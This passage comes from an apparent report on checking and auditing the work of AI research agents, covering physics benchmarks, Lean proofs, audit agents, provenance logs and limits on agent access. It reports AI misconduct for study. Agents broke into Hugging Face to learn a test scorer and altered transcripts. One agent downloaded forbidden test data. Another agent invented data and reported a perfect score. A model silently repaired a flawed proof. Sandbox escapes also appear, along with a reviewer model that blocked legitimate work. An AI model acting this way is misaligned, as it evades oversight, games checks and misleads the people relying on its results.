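GPT-5.4's four failures had all passed the automated checks and test runs. They were among the 15 hardest tasks, which concerned how particles made of three quarks respond to a current, so a physicist who relied on the test runs would have been misled in about one in four of those calculations. In some of the 11 failures with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the numbers were right but in the wrong layout.

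The two models tended to fail on different tasks. GPT-5.4 got all 13 calculations for two-quark particles right, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed five of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed only one of the 15 hardest tasks. Comparing the two models' outputs would therefore have exposed all five of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two-quark failures and at least three of GPT-5.4's four failures, although it would not have shown which model was right. The evidence on repeated runs of one model is less encouraging, because those runs can agree by making the same mistake.

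The researchers also used LQCDMaster to calculate a quantity that nobody had computed before. The result agreed with that of an independently written program within statistical uncertainty. This test is looser than the one in the benchmark because an error smaller than the statistical uncertainty would pass. In the benchmark, matching results differed by no more than about 10⁻¹². Gao and colleagues conclude that new kinds of calculation still need reference results and human review.

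### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, software can check a result without a reference answer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly write these proofs in the language Lean, using its library Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent wrote the proof.

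Lean's kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A short Lean version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

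Trying to prove the statement would expose this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point. The correct version requires a single point x where the function is at least as high as it is at every point y. If someone reverses the order to say that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high, the statement is trivially true, since x can be y itself. An agent could prove it in one line, and later proofs could cite it as if it were the real theorem.

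A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state or prove the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

A valid formal proof does not show that the written argument is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the mistake without mentioning it and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was right.

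*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often this kind of translation changes the meaning. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps in students' proofs (2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), where a check matters most. Often the system had repaired a small error because the code would not compile otherwise.

A prompt can instruct an agent to leave a gap in a proof instead of changing the statement it is trying to prove. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids weakening a claim or adding assumptions to make a proof work. Lean has a placeholder for a missing proof, called "sorry", and the prompt includes the words "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". A person still has to compare the statement with the original, because the agent may not follow the instruction.

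The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how thorough such checks can be. The hypothesis describes where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude that consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

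- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had examined it. People had written it for an earlier project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it themselves. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules with no errors, and reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
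- **It proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including some written by other people in other programming languages.

Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless asked to. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, Breitner's con-leche, is formally verified.

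The checks establish that the Riemann Hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Experts have already examined the statement being proved for only a few results. In another recent project, an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

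### Questions with no cheap independent check

A proof assistant could verify the formula that the health agency uses for its confidence interval. It could not determine whether the temperature file contains real temperatures. How expensive it is to check a result independently depends mainly on the kind of question:

| Question | Independent check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| What are the factors of 8,051? | Multiply 83 by 97 | Almost nothing |
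| Is this theorem true? | Compile a formal proof | Computing time, and an expert to read the statement |
| What is the next value in a difficult calculation? | Test the method on known cases, then use a second method | Small if known cases exist |
| What does a new physics simulation predict? | Write a second program independently | Hours of expert work |
| Does a new training method improve large models? | Train the models again | About as much as the original experiment |
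| Do hot days cause more admissions? | Study other data with different weaknesses | Months of work, without certainty |

When nobody knows the answer to a problem, testing the method on a solved case can make its result credible. One of Padhi's problems asked for a very large whole number. A mathematician had needed 35.9 hours to compute a four-dimensional version of it and estimated that the five-dimensional version would take about a thousand times as long, or roughly four years. Padhi and Claude's method reproduced the four-dimensional number exactly in under three minutes, then produced the five-dimensional one, which has 8,367 digits.

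They had no earlier value to compare the new number with, so they checked it indirectly. The program had assembled the number from its remainders after division by many primes. They calculated remainders for other primes and compared them with those the assembled number gave. This could reveal a mistake in the assembly but not in the formula, because the new remainders came from the same formula. The evidence for the formula was a proof, the exact match in four dimensions and agreement with smaller published values in five dimensions.

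New simulations often lack such a shortcut. For the hardest tasks in the LQCDMaster benchmark, an expert needed about eight hours to write a program and the agent needed 11 minutes. If an expert has to write a second program to check every new result, most of the time saved disappears. A laboratory could write reference programs for a few representative calculations and trust the agent on similar ones, but it would have to judge how similar they are.

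The right answer is usually unknown with real-world data, so the health agency could test the script on artificial admissions with a 5% heat effect built in, stored in the same 40 file formats. If the script recovered an effect of about 5%, that would be evidence that the regression works. If it also reported how many hospitals it had used, a count of 37 would reveal the problem with the unusual dates. Comparing the temperatures with another weather record would catch the file that the code had converted twice.

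These checks take little effort and cover the errors the agent made, but they can't establish that heat causes the rise in admissions. Admissions might rise on hot days because more tourists are in the region, and a script with no data on tourism would give the same 4.1% every time it ran. The agency could look at a region with few tourists, but a different estimate there might reflect a real difference between the populations.

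## How people audit a long run

The checks described so far cover one result at a time, but an agent that works for days can save thousands of results. An auditor has to choose which ones to check and find out how the agent produced each one. Even a complete record may be little help if the auditor can't find the relevant lines in the time available.

### A record too large to read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and why. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated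 scorer for their test worked.

OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. If all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript and no time for the messages and files. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

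Some of what the researchers read was easy to misunderstand. They at first took the word PHASEONE, which appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, about two weeks after the first, they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to the agent that was handing out much of the work. The data also had gaps. OpenAI supplied a fuller set after the researchers reported them, but a small part of the agents' activity was still missing.

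OpenAI decided what METR's researchers could see and could remove confidential details from their report. METR says that it disclosed every important removal. It stands by its findings but admits that it made some choices in writing the report out of concern that other companies might be discouraged from inviting outsiders in. Agents had altered parts of some transcripts, so the harness has to keep its records where the agent cannot write to them.

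### What the record has to contain

To trace a claim back to its origin, an auditor needs at least seven kinds of information, shown here for the hospital task.

| What to keep | In the hospital task | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The exact script that produced the 4.1% | Does the script skip any hospitals? |
| Inputs | The 40 admissions files and the original temperature file | Did the script start from Fahrenheit or Celsius values? |
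| Environment | The versions of Python and pandas | Would another version read the dates differently? |
| Random seeds | The seed for any step that uses random numbers | Can someone else get exactly the same interval? |
| Outputs | All 30,000 characters that the script printed | Did the script print any warnings? |
| Memory reads and writes | The note about "all 40 hospitals" and every session that loaded it | Which later results relied on the note? |
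| Human decisions | The agency's request, approvals and changes of plan | Who chose the definition of a hot day? |

A random seed is the number a program starts from when it generates random numbers, so the same seed produces the same numbers. Without the seed, an auditor who reruns an analysis and gets a slightly different confidence interval can't tell whether the difference comes from chance or from a change in the code.

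The harness needs to copy any input that the agent can overwrite, even if the file is large. If it stored only a hash, auditors could tell that the temperature file had changed during the run, but they couldn't recover the Fahrenheit values.

The research system in *DiscoveryAgent* keeps much of this material. It works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis through a series of queries to more specialised agents. After every query, the harness saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the draft report and the settings. After every round, it saves the round's report from before and after the system merged it into memory, so an auditor can see what the merge left out. If a scientist chose the hypothesis, the record includes that choice and the alternatives. Git, a version-control program, stores each version of the code, labelled with the number of the round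 and query that produced it.

### Following one claim back

A log lists events in order, but the order doesn't establish that one event depended on another. The agent may have read a note just before it wrote a script without using the note. In their survey of ways to trace agents' work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues sort the links between events by how they were recorded. The harness can log directly that a script read a file, but a person or a model has to judge afterwards whether a passage supports a claim. The weakest links are those the agent itself reports, such as a citation or a stated reason for a decision, since an agent can cite a source it never used. To find out whether a note affected a result, someone has to remove the note, replay the step and see whether the agent acts differently.

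The observability and provenance systems compared in the survey don't report signatures or other ways to detect later changes to a record, such as the signed receipts described earlier. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from source to final claim. The researchers found the survey's 71 works by following citations from an initial 15, so they may have missed some.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, divide the chain behind a research claim into three links: from earlier evidence to the idea, from the idea to the code, and from the experiments to the claim. One project by their research system, Xcientist, shows why an auditor has to check each link. The project aimed to improve Graph WaveNet, a model that forecasts road traffic, by adding a correction to its forecasts. The final version reduced the average error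 by about 2%, from 1.588 to 1.556.

Suppose a report credited this gain to one part of the correction, called innovation coverage, which favours information that Graph WaveNet missed. An auditor could follow the claim back like this:

1. **From the claim to the experiments.** The record includes a test without innovation coverage, in which the error rose by 0.0042. The whole gain was 0.032. The test supports a small contribution from this part, but not the claim that it produced the gain.
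2. **From the experiments to the code.** The auditor checks whether the program that ran really added a correction to Graph WaveNet. The first version had replaced Graph WaveNet altogether, so its score was no evidence about the planned addition.
3. **From the idea to its sources.** The auditor opens the passages that the agent cited for its design, and checks that they contain the findings it attributed to them and that those findings hold under similar conditions.

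At each link, the auditor may find that the claim is supported, that it conflicts with the evidence, or that there is not enough in the record to decide. Wang, Li and colleagues used AI to audit claims from Xcientist and three other systems on the same three research tasks. They then used GPT-6 Astra, which could search more widely for evidence, to audit the links that the first audit left unresolved.

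| System | Links checked | Conflicts in the first audit | Links left open | Conflicts after the second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 | 26 (7%) | 4 (1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 (50%) | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 (59%) | 16 (14%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 (42%) | 23 (19%) |

The first audit found conflicts in about 1% of EvoScientist's links, which made it look about as reliable as Xcientist. The rate was that low only because half of the links had too little evidence for anyone to find a conflict. Still, a gap in the record is weak evidence that a claim is false. Of the 198 open links, the second audit found 135 supported and 35 in conflict, and left 28 unsettled.

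The comparison between systems is rough because the researchers were judging their own system and each system made different claims. People reviewed only 20 of the links. They kept the AI's verdict on 14 and judged the other six supported, in most cases after recovering files that the automated audit lacked.

### How much logs and code help

Someone who has only the finished paper can't follow these links. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor gains from the logs and code. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 examples, half of which contained the flaw, from projects by two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for.

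| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing benchmarks that are too easy | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting a misleading measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the attempts that did best on the test | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when given only the paper. Seeing more than the paper helped most with detecting leaked test data, probably because that mistake is in the code and is unlikely to be mentioned in the paper.

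Another of the study's experiments shows how a paper can hide such problems. The researchers secretly reversed 30% of the labels in a test set, so even a perfect method should have scored about 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71.0% in one run, but its code showed that it had used only part of the data, and its paper did not mention this. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs with reversed labels, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller or invented set.

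An accuracy of 74% still leaves many false alarms. Given logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. The researchers also planted some of the flaws, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A newer model would probably do better.

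### Audit agents and planted errors

An *audit agent* is an AI agent that examines the record of another agent's work to answer questions or find errors. *DiscoveryAgent* uses two kinds. One has no tools for writing or editing files and answers questions such as why the system ran an analysis or which file a number came from. The other can also run code to reproduce a result, but it saves its work in a separate folder so that its scripts don't get mixed up with those of the agent under review.

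The developers tested the first kind on research into classifying stars. They took 50 claims from the system's final report and altered 25 to make the results look better, for example by raising a score or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then had to identify the altered claims.

The F1 score measures an auditor's success by combining the share of its flags that are right with the share of altered claims it catches. A perfect auditor scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone.

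The developers gave the same task to auditors of two other systems, a research agent called Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent, and those auditors scored lower. Their misses are good examples of a record that exists but is hard to use:

- A report on Kosmos's work raised the share of stars with measurements in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found just pointed to another file with the true value.
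- Another altered claim lowered the rate at which the model confused two rare kinds of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine auditors noticed. The true figure was in the output of a notebook and missing from the main table of results.
- The coding agent's report had originally warned that the agent used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion of this warning, because the evidence was scattered over several experiments.

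The test measures whether an auditor can spot claims that contradict the record, but not whether the record itself is right. Half of the claims in the test were false, a much higher proportion than in most real reports, so a smaller share of an auditor's flags would be correct in practice.

Audit agents found one substantive error in a study of genes linked to autoimmune disease. To identify families of related genes, the research agent had grouped genes only by the first letters of their names, such as CD. Many of these genes are unrelated, so the conclusion of that round was unsound.

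### Fourteen times or nine times

*DiscoveryAgent* also tests whether audit agents help people. An AI wrote a paper about one of the system's projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and the developers planted 36 errors in it. Eight people then had an hour each to find errors. Four had the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

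| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's abstract states that people with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors. Its introduction gives a different figure, that the proportion of their findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high. Both are correct. The first compares the number of errors each person found (3.50 ÷ 0.25 = 14), and the second compares the share of findings that matched (42.4% ÷ 4.8% ≈ 9). The figures differ because the group with audit agents also reported more findings, 33 compared with 21, or about 1.57 times as many:

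1.57 × 8.9 ≈ 14

Neither figure is precise, because the group without audit agents had only one match. A second match would have halved both figures, from 14 to seven and from nine to about 4.5. A "valid" error here means a planted one, so a real mistake by the AI that wrote the paper would not have counted.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since one group had both an AI assistant and a better record. A third group with an ordinary coding assistant and no checkpoints would show how much each contributed. Even people with both found an average of only 3.5 of the 36 errors.

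The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session it reported an inconsistency in the paper's statistics, then withdrew the finding when the participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it. Someone who copied its answers without checking them would have reported an error that wasn't there.

### Test data in the agent's files

A more serious problem occurred in the protein project itself. The developers had held back part of the data to test the finished model and had told the system not to download it, but the system downloaded it during one autonomous run. An audit agent noticed that the system was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data and identified the round when the download happened.

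The developers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5 and repeated the work from round 6. They also blocked the web addresses known to hold the benchmark's results and isolated the system's files more strictly. Without these changes, the restored agent might have downloaded the same data again. Later audits found no further access to the test data, though this conclusion again depends on audit agents.

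Because of the checkpoints, the developers did not have to repeat or defend five rounds of work. They could trust those rounds only because the record showed when the test data were downloaded. If it had shown only that the data were somewhere in the agent's files, the safe choice would have been to start again.

### What automated auditors miss

Automated auditors have missed important events. Anthropic's AI reviewers overlooked a set of runs with internet access that staff later came across, and leading models rarely identify the exact step where a long run first went wrong. Two studies from 2026 help explain when auditors fail.

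In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) first tested an auditor on short programs that had passed their visible tests. Of these, 110 failed a further set of hidden tests and 150 passed. The auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs after reading each program once. After eight readings, it had flagged 30.0% of them, along with 16.0% of the correct ones. In many of the missed cases, the task description didn't settle what the program should do, so the auditor had no clear standard to apply.

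Suppose an agent has saved 1,000 programs of this kind and 20 are defective. Eight readings of each program would flag about six of the defective ones and 157 of the correct ones. A person would then have to examine about 163 programs to find the six defective ones, and the other 14 would go undetected.

Dong also compared the model with a conventional program that checks whether each number in a report matches its source. In 49 cases, the report, the result file and the log did not all match, and the program caught every one. In another 25, someone had written the same wrong number in all three, so the program caught none. The model caught 23 of these, mostly by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that the difference between two probability distributions was 1, where the report gave 1,000.

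That success may not carry over to a long run. The files were small enough for the model to do the calculation itself, and it can't work through ten years of hospital data in the same way. When Dong planted errors in tables of 120 rows, the model missed every table with duplicated rows and every table with one shuffled column. It was better at spotting values in the wrong units. A simple program written from the description of the data flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables, and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so using both is worthwhile.

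The auditor's results also depend on how its task is worded. When Dong asked it to check one step of a scientific program but described the whole research problem first, it flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because a step didn't solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step as the thing to check, it flagged 36.0% of the correct steps, but it also caught fewer of the defective ones (72.8%, down from 87.7%).

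In the test with reported results, the model flagged 12 of the 74 reports that Dong had meant to be correct, and in eight of those 12 it had found a real defect. Counting an auditor's false alarms accurately therefore requires reading the reports it flags.

The second study, *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026), tested how shortening the record affects an auditor's verdicts. Seven models each judged about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, first from the original record and then with some of the detail hidden. The table gives the share of initially correct verdicts that the models changed to wrong ones or no longer gave.

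| What the auditor no longer saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The separate steps inside a larger operation | 31.0% |
| The work of another agent, apart from its result | 30.9% |
| Older history, after compaction | 20.3% |

A model that fails to reach the correct verdict may give no verdict instead of a wrong one. When separate steps were hidden, models that judged directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Models that had to list their evidence first gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. The second pattern is usually safer for an audit, because a missing verdict gives a person a reason to check the case.

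Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, though asking again without it would have recovered some of them. In a smaller test, asking again with the same shortened record recovered between 22.5% and 33.1% of lost verdicts, while asking with the exact original recovered between 73.6% and 82.5%. The auditor should therefore be able to open the original outputs, even if it starts from a summary.

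### How many results to check

A person can also take a random sample of the stored results and run each again. If 2% of the results are wrong, each one in the sample has a 98% chance of being right, so the chance of finding at least one error in 50 is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

To find at least one with a probability of 95%, the person would have to check 149. The number depends heavily on how common errors are:

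| Share of results that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

If all 50 results are right, the person still can't conclude that the rest are. The sample would contain no errors 5% of the time even if 5.8% of all results were wrong, so it rules out only error rates above about 6%. If 20 of 1,000 results are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, and correcting it leaves the other 19 in place. An error in the sample is therefore mainly a reason to look for its cause and check everything else that the cause could have affected.

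Sampling works better for questions about common events. In the Hugging Face investigation, researchers examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinating agent. That puts the true share between about 15% and 49%, a wide range, but enough to show that the coordinating agent influenced many more than a few others.

These calculations assume that a check reveals an error whenever there is one. Rerunning the same script often doesn't, as with the script that printed zero US sales. If 2% of results are wrong and half of those errors survive a rerun, rerunning would reveal errors in only 1% of results, so the person needs 299 checks instead of 149. Using a separate method or comparing with a known value takes longer per result, but the person may need to check fewer results.

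A random sample also gives every result the same chance of being checked, however much later work depends on it. In the earlier example, one wrong population figure affected 20 later results. Rerunning those 20 would not expose the error, and a random sample of 50 from 1,000 results would include the figure itself only 5% of the time. With a record of which results used which inputs, an auditor could find the figures used in the most later results and check those first. In the example, that would mean comparing the population figure with the census.

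## Arguments for and against limiting code and memory

An audit finds errors after the agent has made them. Tighter limits on what an agent can do would prevent some errors but also some useful work. Whoever sets up a research agent has to decide what it may do without asking and what it may write to memory.

### The case for full access

The argument for letting a research agent run any code has three premises and a conclusion:

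1. Research needs operations that nobody can list beforehand.
2. Checking an agent's results costs less than supervising its steps.
3. A sandbox limits the harm that the agent's code can do.
4. The agent should therefore have full access inside a sandbox, and people should check what it produces.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, applied much of this reasoning in a project called autoresearch. The announcement, which Garry's List quotes, describes an agent that improves a language model's training program "in an autonomous loop". The agent may change anything in that program, including the model's design. A list of approved changes would have limited it to ideas people had already thought of.

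The first premise is true of some steps. When The AI Scientist found that its developers had forgotten to create a results folder, it needed general access to fix the problem. But much of ordinary data analysis is loading files, filtering rows and joining tables. A harness can provide checked tools for those steps and a command line for everything else. The premise therefore supports giving the agent a command line, but not having the agent use it for every step.

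The second premise depends on how often agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates this for the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone.

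Suppose a person checks every result and does the task themselves whenever the agent has failed. Using the agent then saves time if:

time to check < chance of success × time the task would take a person

For a three-hour task, the check has to take less than 45 minutes if the chance of success is 25%, 83 minutes if it is 46%, and 142 minutes if it is 79%. The formula assumes that the check is always right and that failed attempts are worthless. It also leaves out the cost of the agent. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

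Approving every command could easily take longer than that. If the agent issues 300 commands and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take 100 minutes, and the person still has to check the answer. The second premise therefore seems right when the alternative is command-by-command approval and the result is easy to check. It fails for a new training method, which takes about as much work to retest as it did to test the first time.

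People can also help occasionally without watching every step. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's previous report, from September, needed human intervention. The report's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are likely to be the hardest to check.

The third premise is the weakest. Sandboxes sometimes fail, as in the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents got past the intended boundaries despite existing controls, in tests with reduced safeguards. Even a perfect sandbox protects only what is outside it. The agent can still damage the data and notes inside, and a false finding in its report can still mislead readers.

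### Where full access works best

Autoresearch suits full access unusually well because it scores results automatically and the agent's changes are easy to reverse. One file prepares the data and contains the scoring code, which the agent is supposed to leave alone. The agent edits a second file that contains the training program, and a person edits a third that contains instructions.

In each experiment, the agent changes the training program, saves the new version in Git and trains a small model for five minutes. The score is the average number of bits per byte the model uses to encode text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise goes back to the previous version. Because the training time is fixed, a change can't improve the score just by making the model train for longer.

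*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents ran 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. Together, these cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by 11%, from about 2.02 hours to 1.80. The other 680 or so experiments used computing time but needed little human attention.

The test on a larger model matters because some useless changes will score better by luck. If each of 680 useless changes had a 2% chance of doing so, about 14 would look like improvements. A speedup on another model shows that the changes worked as a group, though a few may have contributed nothing.

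Even when a score can be trusted, the record of what produced it may be inaccurate. In an article for O'Reilly, a developer describes running autoresearch overnight on a rented computer. After 40 experiments, the agent had kept nine changes, improved the score by 5.9% and cut memory use from 44 GB to 17 GB. But experiments 30 to 38 brought no improvement, so the developer read the logs. A linter, a program that tidies code automatically, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file.

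The scores were accurate for a rate of 0.3, but the agent treated them as results for 0.5. It compared the versions stored in Git and did not check the file that ran. The developer lost about four hours of computing and estimates that three lines of code to check the file before each experiment would have prevented the loss. If an agent had stored lessons from those experiments, they would have included conclusions about settings it had never tested.

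### The case for least privilege

*Least privilege* is a principle of computer security under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Applied to research agents, the argument is:

1. Any one task needs only a small part of what a computer allows.
2. An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, whether because of a mistake, an attempt to cheat or an instruction planted by an outsider.
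3. People often discover harm late, and some harm is permanent.
4. The agent should therefore start with minimal access and receive more when the task requires it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in sandboxes during research, along with blocking safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also restricted internet access after the incidents in their tests. These measures limit what an agent can reach but not what code it can run inside the sandbox, so someone who favours full access there could also accept them.

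The second premise is the strongest, because a missing permission blocks an action whatever the agent's reasons for attempting it. The premise also applies to memory. The developer in the O'Reilly article had agents rewrite 15 sets of reusable instructions for Claude Code. They changed 13, and three of those became worse in some way. One agent removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had documented its purpose and the agent thought it was unnecessary. If the agents had only been allowed to propose changes, the developer could have rejected that one before it took effect.

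A harness can treat findings the same way, letting the agent write drafts freely while controlling which ones later sessions load. Anti-Persistence goes further and discards written lessons after each task, but then the agent also loses the correct ones.

The first premise is harder to apply because what a research task requires often becomes clear only during the work. Permissions that are too narrow can also cause silent errors. Before the rewrite, some of the developer's instruction sets lacked permission for tools they needed and failed without warning.

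One argument against least privilege is that it makes agents less capable. In a hypothetical survey, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep their agents. This shows that researchers value the agents, but not how much of that value depends on broad permissions.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that strict review can lower an agent's success rate. In the study, a small AI model reviewed every action before an agent could carry it out. The reviewer saw the task, recent messages and the proposed action, and the harness blocked the action if the reviewer judged it unsafe or gave an unreadable reply. Adding the reviewer reduced GPT-5.4's success rate on engineering tasks from 62.2% to 34.1%. The rate for the weaker GPT-5.4 mini barely changed, going from 33.7% without the reviewer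 to 36.2% with it.

Some of the blocks were justified. In one case, the reviewer stopped an agent from rewriting a file that the task instructions said to treat as evidence. The reviewer had 4 billion parameters, and a more capable one with 100 times as many would probably block less legitimate work. Still, the test shows that a poor reviewer can prevent a good agent from completing almost half of the tasks it would otherwise complete.

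Human approval adds delay, since an agent that requests it at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning. It can also become a formality. If a person receives 300 requests a day, reads one in ten and approves the rest, about 90% of the harmful commands will be approved without being read. The log will still show that a person approved them, which could later mislead an auditor.

### Checking common operations

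A harness can also make an agent's choices easier to check without forbidding any code. *Fail Loudly* tests this approach with RADAR, a system for data analysis. The agent works through eight types of operation, each with fixed fields for details such as the input tables:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Discover | Finds relevant files |
| Bash | Runs commands on the command line |
| Scan | Loads a table |
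| UnionScan | Stacks several tables into one |
| Probe | Lists a column's values, range and share of missing entries |
| Query | Runs a query in the database language SQL |
| Python | Runs Python code |
| Answer | Submits the result |

One of RADAR's checks could have caught the mistake in the sales task. Suppose the agent uses Probe to list the values in the country column and then writes a query for "United States". If the list is complete and contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns the two real values.

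The list has to be complete because a value missing from the first few rows might appear further down. RADAR separately counts the distinct values in the column. It treats the list as complete if the list has exactly that many entries, with no repeats, and the count is below a set limit. If the agent never ran Probe on the column, RADAR lets the query through.

Another check covers joins. An agent without these checks tried to put two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify how to pair the rows, so the database combined each row of one ranking with every row of the other and returned 25 rows instead of five. RADAR rejects such a query until the agent either gives a pairing rule or explicitly requests all the combinations.

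When a filter or join returns nothing, RADAR examines the data and sends a diagnosis along with the empty result. It doesn't reject the result, because the empty table may be correct.

The researchers compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. One of these, DABStep, consists of financial data questions that its developers divided into easy and hard.

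| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors, all 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
| No answer delivered, all 1,054 tasks | 84 | 24 |
| Correct answers, 378 hard DABStep tasks | 22.8% | 47.1% |
| Correct answers, 72 easy DABStep tasks | 86.1% | 80.6% |

RADAR made 28.6% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR. It also delivered more answers, so the drop did not come from refusing to answer. RADAR gave about 92 more correct answers on hard tasks and about four fewer on easy ones. The loss on easy tasks could be chance, or the extra structure may sometimes interfere with simple questions.

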